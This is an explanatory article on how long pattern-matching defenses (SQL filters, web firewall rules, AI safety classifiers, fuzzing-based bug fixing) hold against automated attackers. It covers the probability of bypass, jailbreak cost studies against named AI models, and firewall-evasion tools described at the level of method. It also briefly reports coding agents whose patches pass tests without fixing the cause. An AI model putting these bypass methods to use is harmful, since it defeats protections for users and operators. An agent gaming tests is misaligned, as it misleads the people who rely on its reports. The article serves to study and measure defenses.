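# How long pattern-matching defenses last against automated attackers

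## Enumerative defenses, structural controls and how time to bypass is measured

Many computer defenses are enumerative, meaning they block inputs that match a list, a rule or a learned pattern of known attacks and let the rest through. For example, antivirus programs compare files with a catalog of known malware, web application firewalls (WAFs) block requests to a website that look hostile, and AI chatbot companies screen messages for attempts to extract dangerous instructions. A structural control is a design that removes the capability an attack needs, whatever form the attack takes, so it doesn't have to recognize the attack.

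An automated searcher is a program or AI agent that proposes an attack, observes the result and tries again without a person at each step. It can try thousands of variants, while someone writing each one by hand may give up after a few dozen. The searcher looks for a bypass, which is an input that passes the defense and still does what the defense is meant to prevent. Researchers measure the time to bypass as the number of attempts, the hours or the money an attacker uses before finding one.

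### One attack, two answers

Applications use a language called SQL to query databases. For example, a website that shows customers their balance sends its database a line of SQL containing the customer's name. If the programmer builds that line by adding the visitor's text directly to a partial command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter everything in the database.

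The enumerative defense against SQL injection is a filter that rejects any request containing suspicious strings, such as SQL keywords or stray quotation marks. The filter can miss attacks because databases accept the same command in many spellings, and it can reject legitimate requests that contain names such as O'Brien.

The structural defense against SQL injection is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with gaps for the values, and passes in the visitor's text afterwards as a value. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security nonprofit, explains that the database then always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user supplies. If an attacker enters SQL in a customer name field, the database looks for a customer with that name and fails to find one.

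Parameterized queries also have gaps. A programmer cannot pass a table name, column name or sort direction as a parameter. OWASP recommends redesigning the query in those cases or checking the value against an allowlist, which accepts only specified inputs. It strongly discourages escaping, in which the programmer neutralizes dangerous characters in the input, because escaping is not guaranteed to stop every injection. Parameterized queries also don't stop a visitor from substituting another customer's valid account number. Preventing that requires a separate control that limits what each account can read.

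In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, thanks to better defaults. OWASP's guidance still describes SQL injection vulnerabilities as very common. David C and OWASP probably disagree about how many programmers have applied the fix everywhere, since neither doubts that it works where it has been applied.

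### Why lists of bad inputs run out

The American nonprofit MITRE lists the filter's weakness in its standard catalog of software flaws as *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The entry, called "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020, covers any protection mechanism that relies on an incomplete list of inputs, or properties of inputs, that policy forbids or that need neutralizing. In one of its examples, a product blocked executable files by their extension but accepted shortcut files, which an attacker could use just as well. In another, an interface for generating text with a language model checked file paths but missed the backslash, which separates folders on Windows.

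Under this definition, a list is flawed only if it is incomplete. A complete list is hard to write because what it must include depends on software its author may never have seen. Some characters have a special meaning in one command interpreter and none in others, and some web browsers support constructs that the rest ignore. When there is a parsing mismatch, meaning that the filter and the program it protects read the same input differently, a list that is thorough for input as the filter reads it can still miss many inputs that are dangerous to the program. According to MITRE, lists are also incomplete because developers use them as a quick fix instead of repairing the root cause, and tend to cover only the best-known bad inputs. MITRE recommends using lists only to spot suspicious activity, alongside a mechanism that identifies good input.

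The firewall designer Marcus Ranum had already made a broader version of this case. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) gave second place to "Enumerating Badness", the habit of listing every known attack in order to block it. Ranum thought the habit made sense when there were perhaps 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. Listing those 30 and refusing to run anything else would be less work and would also stop malware that nobody had cataloged. By Ranum's test, any product that needs regular signature updates is enumerating badness.

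Ranum applied the same reasoning to an online banking site. The client wanted equipment that would divert known attacks to a dead end. Ranum persuaded the client to instead divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and reported that the site had held up well.

The argument depends on the list of good things being shorter than the list of bad ones. Ranum anticipated the complaint that a large company cannot know all the programs it relies on, and answered that a chief technology officer who has no idea what is running has a bigger problem. That reply is fair for programs, but it does not apply to a search box, a comment form or a chatbot, where legitimate input can be almost anything a person might write. An allowlist of programs also does not help when the vulnerability is in one of the 30 programs it allows.

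Defenses for free text can use learned classifiers, which are models trained on examples of attacks and of harmless inputs. A classifier can catch phrasings that appear on no list, which is a real advance on matching strings. But it still sorts inputs by their resemblance to its training examples, and a harmful input that doesn't resemble them gets through, so classifiers belong with the enumerative defenses. Attackers already take this into account. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested AI models for the research organization FAR.AI. They used public jailbreaks (inputs that make an AI model give help its developer means it to refuse) as a source of mechanisms to rebuild in new wording. They expected verbatim copies to do worse, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely.

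A language model also has no equivalent of the parameterized query. David C explains that it processes its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no boundary between the two for a database-style fix to enforce. A structural control therefore has to sit outside the model and limit what the model's output can do.

### The simplest model of a search

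Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of passing the defense, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/*p*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example with *p* at 1%. Ninety attempts bring the chance of a success to about 60%, although no single attempt has become any better.

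The clock time depends on how fast the searcher can try:

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts needed | At 10 attempts a minute | At 1,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 69 days | about 17 hours |

A filter that lets through one attempt in 10,000 is strong against a person typing, but it lasts only ten minutes on average against the faster searcher. Making it a hundred times harder to pass raises that average to 17 hours, which is how long the slower searcher needed to get past the original filter.

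These are averages, and individual searches vary widely. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, half of all searches succeed within about 6,900 attempts, and about 63% succeed within 10,000. An attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of a bypass, which takes half an hour at the faster rate.

The top row of the table is relevant to a long-running dispute over whether a security fix can be perfect. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that parameterized queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, and that a programmer who misapplies them can correct the mistake and restore full protection. He rejects the common defense of filters that work 99% of the time, which is that no security fix is perfect. The arithmetic supports him if "99%" means that one independent attempt in a hundred gets through, because an automated attacker can make a hundred attempts with almost no effort.

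Suppose the defender now bans any account after 20 failed attempts. With *p* still at 1 in 10,000, each account has a chance of 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%, of succeeding before the ban, so the attacker uses about 500 accounts on average. The expected number of attempts is still roughly 10,000, but the attacker now needs a new account for every 20 of them. If opening an account takes a phone number or a payment card, this may be by far the largest expense of the attack. The ban also gives the defender about 500 suspicious accounts to examine. The ban works only if the defender can tell failed attacks from ordinary mistakes and link them to an account. An attacker with a private copy of the filter can practice on it without triggering any bans.

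### Where the model goes wrong

Real attackers learn from each attempt. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, and someone guessing blindly may need to try all of them. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, 40 tries are enough. A defense that reveals why it refused an input, or how close the input came to passing, gives attackers similar feedback, so 1/*p* calculated from blind guesses will greatly overestimate the number of tries they need.

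Knowledge from earlier attacks has a similar effect. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, had experts build another 500 from the same techniques, and counted how many worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) met that bar. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The experts and random search did best in the same subjects, so the experts seem to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently. The value of *p* therefore depends on both the defense and the attacker.

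The success rate of attacks can also fall as a search goes on. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that when a program refined its jailbreaks step by step, successes clustered in the first steps.

Some requests are also easier to break than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let *p* vary from one harmful request to the next, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts each then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decline in the single-*p* model. The parameter α describes how many requests are very hard to break. With the values used in one of their simulations, α = 0.4 and β = 4, an average attempt succeeds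 about 9% of the time. If every request had that 9% chance, practically all would be broken within 100 attempts. When the chance varies between requests, about 74% are broken within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

Comparing attacks or defenses on a single attempt can be misleading. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the text in simple ways did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They could also forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. A defender can therefore estimate the success rate of a long attack without running all of it, provided the attacker keeps to the same method.

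Defenders can also add a rule that blocks a working bypass overnight, and the searcher then starts again with a somewhat different *p*. The value of a bypass therefore depends on how long it goes unnoticed, which the simple model leaves out.

When a parameterized query handles the visitor's text, *p* is zero for that query because no spelling of an injection will work on it. An attacker making 1,000 attempts a minute gets no further than one making ten. Speed helps only in finding another weakness, such as a query that the programmer forgot to convert or one that includes a user-supplied table name. Because of such weaknesses, the chance of a successful attack on the whole application may still be well above zero.

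Testing cannot establish that *p* is exactly zero, so that claim has to come from an argument about the design. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the usual statistical bound puts *p* below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Ten thousand failures lower the bound to about 0.03%.

### What a "time to bypass" counts

Attempts are the easiest unit to record but among the hardest to compare, because one attempt may be a single web request and another may take hours of computation and several helper models before anything reaches the target. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attempt budget could decide which attack looked better. On the Vicuna model, a method that rewrites the request repeatedly beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. The rewriting method trailed by 50 points when they allowed both methods five responses and cut its parallel searches from five to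 one.

Time to bypass can be measured in machine hours or human hours. For AI safeguards the common measure is expert time, which has risen in some cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find biological-misuse jailbreaks between two models released six months apart. The time also depends on the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An hour of an expert's time draws on years of training, so these figures should not be converted into hours of automated search.

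Measuring cost in dollars puts different kinds of attacks on one scale. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks against chatbots, divides the average budget per target by the success rate, so the result includes spending on failed attacks. An attacker who spends $2 on each target and succeeds with one in ten pays $20 per success. This figure can then be divided by the cost per success against the same model without its defense. A ratio of 1 means the defense has not raised the attacker's cost.

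Timm and colleagues estimate the price of finding one reusable jailbreak. Roughly, they multiply the price of an attempt by the number of candidates an attacker tries and by the number of attempts spent on each. They assume the attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests, and pays for a full test of about a hundred only if it works on at least half of the eight. They also discount near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are not ten separate weaknesses. In July 2026 the estimates ran from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where they found no reusable jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would have paid $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, so the price depends heavily on the attacker's method.

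Random combinations of fixed techniques produced no such jailbreak in any subject for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost of finding one this way was reported as more than $14,200. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which might cost less or more.

The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and its 67 techniques, most of them drawn from published papers, code and online forums. Reported times to bypass rarely include this kind of prior research. An attacker starting from nothing would pay much more than $102 for the first jailbreak, although anyone can then download the finished result for free.

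Few studies report how many alarms an attack would set off. Ten thousand attempts in ten minutes take little computing power but are extremely conspicuous. David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone an attack against a live system, so a defender who watches for failed calls to the system's tools may catch them early. A defense that fails after 10,000 attempts may still have given the defender enough time to respond, if someone was reading the logs by the hundredth attempt.

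Studies also differ in when they stop timing. Some measure the time to the first bypass of any kind. Others measure the time to a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each. Researchers choose how many requests count as "many"; FAR.AI set the threshold at 75% of 72 requests in a subject. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes an attack that succeeds at least once in several tries from one that succeeds every time. If an attack works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, and the chance of ten out of ten is 0.1%. A thief who needs one password cares about the chance of a single success, while a criminal selling a dependable service cares more about the chance of succeeding every time.

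Measuring time to bypass also requires deciding which successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the answers in several ways. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI grader that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. They read the final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

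## Fuzzing and the repair of software one bug at a time

Software makers usually fix security bugs one at a time, as people find them. A correct fix is as strong as a parameterized query at the spot where the programmer applies it, because no input can trigger that bug again. But a large program contains many bugs that nobody has found, and each fix removes only one bug. Repairing bugs one at a time is therefore an enumerative defense, even when every repair is perfect. Switching to a memory-safe language is a structural control, because it rules out a class of memory errors.

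An attacker gets past one-by-one repair by finding a bug that the maker hasn't fixed yet. Researchers have measured how long this takes most thoroughly for fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, some of them malformed. Among defenders, Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By 2020 Google had used more than 25,000 machines to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

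### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

Consider a fuzzer testing an image viewer. It starts with a few small image files and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a file from the collection.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping some bits or duplicating a block of bytes.
3. Open the changed file in the viewer and record which parts of the viewer's code run.
4. Add the file to the collection if it reached code that no earlier file had reached, and otherwise discard it.

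The fuzzer also saves any file that crashes the viewer, so that someone can work out which bug caused the crash.

Step 4 makes the fuzzer coverage-guided. Suppose the viewer processes a file only if its first four bytes match a fixed marker, and checks those bytes one after another. A blind fuzzer that fills in all four at random has one chance in 256⁴ of matching the marker, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes 50 days. A coverage-guided fuzzer that randomly changes one of the four bytes on each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right. When it does, the viewer moves on to its next check, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and builds on it. Getting all four bytes right takes about 4,100 tries on average, or four seconds.

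The feedback doesn't help if the viewer compares all four bytes in a single step. The viewer then runs the same code for a file with three correct bytes as for a file with none, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once.

### What the next bug costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how this kind of search scales. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The programs included 263 from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. They estimated the effect of more machines by rescaling time instead of running more machines. If one machine found a bug after 512 minutes, they assumed 512 machines would find it after one minute.

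Known bugs could be rediscovered quickly with enough machines. On the test suite, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This estimate comes from dividing the times by 512, so the speedup is more an assumption than a finding. It is also optimistic, because real machines have to share what they find. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that kept separate collections of inputs scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

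Each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities within a fixed time, so finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines. This result depends on how the discoveries were spread over time, and rescaling the clock does not guarantee it. On the test suite, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached also grew logarithmically.

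Böhme and Falk explain the pattern by extending the simple model of a search to many bugs. If bug *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of being hit by each input, the expected number of different bugs found with *n* inputs is

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. They suggest that the chances follow a power law, in which a few bugs are easy to hit and a great many are extremely rare. The fuzzer soon uses up the easy ones. The exponential cost disappears if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to hit, or if only one is left.

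For example, take a program with six bugs, each ten times harder to hit than the one before, and machines that each try a million inputs an hour:

| Bug | Chance per input | Average time, 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 36 seconds | 4 seconds | under 1 second |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
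| D | 1 in 10 million | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| E | 1 in 100 million | 4 days | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| F | 1 in 1 billion | 6 weeks | 4 days | 10 hours |

Ten times as many machines find any given bug ten times sooner, but each tenfold increase adds only about one bug to the total found in a ten-hour run. On average, one machine finds 3.7 of the six bugs in that time, ten machines find 4.7, and a hundred find 5.6.

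### One bug or all of them

Suppose the defender of this program runs one machine for ten hours and correctly fixes every bug it finds. An attacker who then runs one machine for ten hours has about a 30% chance of finding a bug that the defender missed, because two random searches rarely produce identical results. With ten machines the attacker's chance is about 75%, and with a hundred it is 98%. The defender would have to run the one machine for about 125 days to have a 95% chance of finding bug F, and would still not know that F was the last bug.

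Böhme and Falk imagine a similar contest involving Google. Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. For an attacker with five million machines, twice Google's number, they put the chance of finding at least one bug at about 15% or less. That estimate seems too low if the logarithmic rule holds exactly. If a hundredfold increase in machines yields five bugs, a doubling yields 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 on average, which makes the chance of finding at least one better than even.

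The exponential growth in the effort needed to find new bugs still gives the defender some protection. Once the easy bugs are gone, an attacker with the same tools needs a lot of effort to find each extra one, so even brief fuzzing is worthwhile. *ToFu* (2026) used a fuzzer with starting inputs written by a language model to test the tool servers that AI agents call. It found 231 of its 253 confirmed bugs within a minute of fuzzing per tool. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes to find, in longer runs.

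The attacker may not have the same tools, however. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the researchers Böhme and Falk consulted, pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. A method that made bug F in the table as easy to hit as bug C would save the attacker six weeks without any extra machines.

### Language models join the search

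The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether language models could provide such a method. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed its final, held in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other tools. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

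The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25.

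DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, meaning any success that scored points, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it. That figure cannot include all the spending. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but seven perfect teams could have achieved only about 1,400 on the planted flaws. The $152 figure may be based only on the $82,000 spent on language models. The full total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, although it also paid for patches and for several teams finding the same flaws.

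Many patches that pass automatic tests are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a crashing input for each of the 63 flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed the tests. Some stopped the crash without repairing its cause, and others blocked only one of several ways to trigger the bug. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents now repair about 45 of the 63 correctly, and that about 80% of their passing patches are right. The other 20% are dangerous because a maker who trusts the tests will consider the bug fixed while attackers can still exploit it.

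Google's *A summer of security* describes Big Sleep, an AI agent that its DeepMind and Project Zero teams built to look for unknown vulnerabilities. By November 2024 it had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed the error the same day, before it reached an official release, according to TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats*. In the summer of 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped to find another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google's threat intelligence team had supplied clues. The defender would then have caught up with the attackers just in time, but SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that Google refused to explain how it had been done.

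Big Sleep also found a flaw in one of the compilers inside V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) later found the same kind of mistake in another V8 compiler. Their system gives an AI agent a past bug and asks it to work out the underlying cause and look for the same cause elsewhere. In about a month it found 37 different bugs in V8, after working through roughly 750 of the 3,146 past bugs they had collected. They could not afford to process the rest. Attackers can use public bug reports in the same way, so fixing one bug may help them find related ones that the maker has missed.

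### Fuzzers and agents on the same code

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the competition's 63 flaws. They made its job easier by running it only on the entry points that led to flaws, and gave each entry point 16 processor cores and three runs of up to six hours. The fuzzer found 34 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competitors' AI systems found 22 of the 29 flaws it missed, leaving seven that neither found.

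The systems did especially well when an input had to follow a strict format, or when the program decoded or decompressed it before reaching the flaw. Coverage feedback often fails in these cases because a near miss looks like any other failure, whereas a language model can read the code and write a valid input. For 15 of the 22 flaws, however, the organizers had helped the systems by showing them which code had recently changed.

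Nearly all the competing systems also included fuzzers, so the comparison doesn't show that agents can replace them. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a report by the winning team, Team Atlanta, describes seven vulnerabilities that neither the team's agents nor its fuzzer found alone. The agents could build a well-formed file containing an attack, and the fuzzer could then try millions of variations on it.

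Coding agents have since become much cheaper to use. In tests published by OpenSSF, an open-source security group, Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model found 47 of 51 flaws from the final in at least one of three trials. A trial cost about $11 on average in language-model fees. The tests left out 12 of the original 63 flaws, so the score isn't directly comparable with the finalists' 54.

Fuzzers still outperform language-model testing systems on some code. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared one such system with OSS-Fuzz, giving each three hours. The language-model system reached more code in most of the libraries tested, but OSS-Fuzz did better on SQLite and the image library libpng, which both have a lot of code for handling malformed input. In *AIJon* (2026), a language model added annotations to programs to steer a fuzzer toward interesting behavior.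 The annotations sped up the discovery of 16 vulnerabilities and slowed it for 18.

Agents also create more work after the search than fuzzers do. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, and anyone can rerun that input. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, used agents to look for bugs in 2026 and spent most of its effort separating real findings from convincing false ones. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug* explains that an agent's report includes a severity rating and working code, and reads the same whether or not the bug is real.

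### Whether reasoning escapes the exponential cost

Böhme and Falk's result applies to a searcher that draws inputs at random, with a fixed chance of hitting each bug. An agent that reads code can change those chances as it searches. After finding one bug, it can look for similar ones, as Park and Yun's agent did, or move to a part of the program that seems more likely to contain bugs.

The most direct evidence comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven AI models 12 components from the core of Windows, without source code or any hint of where the bugs were. Each model could write up to three million tokens (fragments of text) per component. If discoveries grew with the logarithm of effort, the third million tokens should yield about 58% as many new bugs as the second. The results for three of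 the models were:

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Third million under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Grok's and DeepSeek's bug finding slowed even more than the rule predicts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sped up. Sol's late speedup is the best evidence that a searcher that reasons can avoid the exponential growth in effort, but a threefold increase in effort is too small to establish a long-term trend. Of Sol's 116 bugs, 99 were in three components that read disk images, so it may just have reached code with unusually many bugs. Ordinary fuzzers can also speed up late in a run. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the libxml2 library for three months, progress jumped partway through and then became logarithmic again.

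Agents still seem to search partly at random. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran identical AI scans of the same JavaScript code five times. Of 158 findings that matched those of the security company Snyk's scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of 161 other findings, only 22 appeared every time and 80 appeared just once. Some of those 80 may be false alarms, but if many are real, then agents, like fuzzers, find the easy bugs every time and the rarer ones only by luck.

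Different models also miss different bugs. In *SWE-Test* (2026), five models searched the same programs for 12 hours each and made 18 confirmed discoveries of 13 distinct bugs. If the models had already found most of the bugs they were capable of finding, their lists would probably have overlapped more. A model can read the code containing a bug and still miss it. Kim and colleagues counted 110 discoveries of previously unknown Windows bugs by individual models. In 77 of them, another model had already inspected the function containing the bug, after no more work than the model that found it, and never reported a bug there.

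Switching to a better model can lower the price of a bug much more than spending more on an old one. Sol found 4.6 times as many bugs as Grok for about the same money, at an average of $37 each. Across all their experiments, Kim and colleagues spent $53,500 on tokens and found 146 distinct bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Many attackers could afford that price of about $370 per bug.

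These differences make it risky to assume a program is safe because one scanner has stopped finding bugs in it. A company that had checked the 12 Windows components with Grok alone would have seen new discoveries fall from 18 to 6 to 1 and might have concluded that few bugs remained, even though an attacker using Sol would have found many more.

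## Web firewall rules tested by automated mutation

A company that cannot repair every flaw in its website can put a web application firewall in front of it. In an article for the security company Quarkslab, Bod (2026) describes the usual order of checks. The firewall first drops requests from blocked addresses, temporarily banned clients and anyone who sends too many requests in a short time. It then decodes the remaining requests and compares their contents with rules describing known attacks.

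The most common collection of rules is the OWASP Core Rule Set, which runs on the open-source firewall ModSecurity and on commercial products such as Cloudflare's. Because many legitimate requests match a rule by accident, each match adds points rather than blocking the request outright, and the firewall blocks the request when the total passes a threshold. Suppose one rule adds 3 points for a database keyword and another adds 4 for a stray quotation mark. With a threshold of 5, the firewall blocks a request only if it matches both.

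Setting the threshold too high can make the firewall useless. *WAPP* (2026), from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, tested five textbook attacks on Coraza, another open-source firewall that uses the Core Rule Set. Coraza blocked all five at the recommended threshold of 5 and none at a threshold of 100. The rule set also has numbered "paranoia levels". Higher levels turn on stricter rules, which catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests.

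False alarms constrain web firewalls. Qu, Ling and Wu say in *AutoSpear*, a 2022 conference talk on getting past firewalls, that the conference website's firewall blocked them when they submitted their material. In *WAFBOOSTER*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that two of the eight firewalls they tested rejected about a third of legitimate requests.

### Why more rules leave gaps

A firewall inspects a request before the application does, so it has to predict how the application will parse it. Applications parse requests differently. If a request contains the same field twice, PHP keeps the last value, the Python frameworks Flask and Django keep the first, and ASP.NET joins the two. A firewall that always parses such requests the same way will misread them for some of the applications it protects. Bod treats such parsing mismatches as the common weakness behind the many ways of disguising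 an attack.

A new rule doesn't fix a mismatch between how the firewall and the application decode a request, because the firewall applies the rule to its own decoded version. The rule may catch one disguised attack, but the attacker can disguise it in another way that the firewall also decodes wrongly. To remove the mismatch, the firewall would have to decode every request exactly as the application, its framework and its database do, even after every software update.

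Another limit is that most rules are regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. SQL lets programmers nest commands to any depth, and a regular expression in the strict sense cannot keep track of unlimited nesting. Qu and colleagues raised this point against earlier attack tools, which used text patterns to rewrite SQL, but it applies equally to firewalls. ModSecurity also has an engine that analyzes the structure of SQL, but AutoSpear got past both the engine and the patterns by combining small rewrites, each aimed at one of them.

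### Search tools before 2025

The simplest tools apply fixed rewrites. SQLMap, an open-source program for testing SQL injection, comes with scripts that each change an attack's appearance in one way, and the user chooses which to apply. Detectors trained with machine learning can still catch most attacks rewritten this way. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) applied five fixed rewrites to 2,291 attacks. Its main detector missed 6 of the original attacks and 83 after the most effective rewrite.

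Guided tools use the defense's responses to choose the next rewrite. The main tests of guided tools that don't use language models date from 2020 to 2022 and are out of date because the firewalls have since changed.

In *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020), Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues attacked learned classifiers that return a confidence score. Their program repeatedly rewrote an attack without changing its meaning, checked the new score and continued from whichever version scored lowest. The score showed whether a rewrite had brought the attack closer to getting through. A single run guided by the score got past every classifier they tried, while a hundred unguided runs failed against the four most robust ones. They tracked the score by round, with several rewrites in each round, and did not report how many requests they made before the first bypass.

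Commercial firewalls usually reveal only whether they blocked a request, which was all the information AutoSpear needed. It split an attack into its grammatical parts and tried combinations of equivalent parts, spending more attempts on combinations that had worked well so far. Qu and colleagues tested it against seven firewalls in their default settings, allowing 100 requests per attack. Against ModSecurity, AutoSpear succeeded with 10% to 12% of attacks in three of four request formats and 49% to 58% in the fourth. Against Amazon's AWS WAF, it succeeded with 14% to 32% in ordinary formats and 89% to nearly 100% when the request carried its data as JSON, a common data format. AWS WAF had missed more than 60% of the JSON attacks before any rewriting, so the search accounts for only part of that success rate.

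Qu and colleagues did not report the number of attempts before the first bypass either, but their request budget limits the average number of requests per bypass. An attacker who sends at most 100 requests for each attack and succeeds with one attack in ten needs at most 1,000 requests per bypass on average. All seven vendors confirmed the findings, and three had fixed the flaws by the time of the talk.

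Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh (2023) provide the best count of attempts in *RAT*, work that dates from 2021. They generated 2.4 million SQL injection attacks, sorted them into 25 groups of similar ones, and used reinforcement learning to train a program by rewarding it for choosing groups whose members got through. They also tried every attack to learn how many could pass. When they placed the attack in an ordinary field of the web address, about one in 14,000 passed ModSecurity and one in 20,000 passed NAXSI, another open-source firewall.

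RAT made an average of 142 blocked attempts before its first bypass of ModSecurity and 209 before its first bypass of NAXSI. Blind guessing would take about 100 times as many. At 0.74 seconds per request, the speed measured in a test over the internet, RAT's search would take two or three minutes. The advantage was smaller where bypasses were more common. About one in 1,300 attacks placed in a cookie passed ModSecurity, and RAT needed 179 attempts to find one, about a seventh as many as blind guessing would take.

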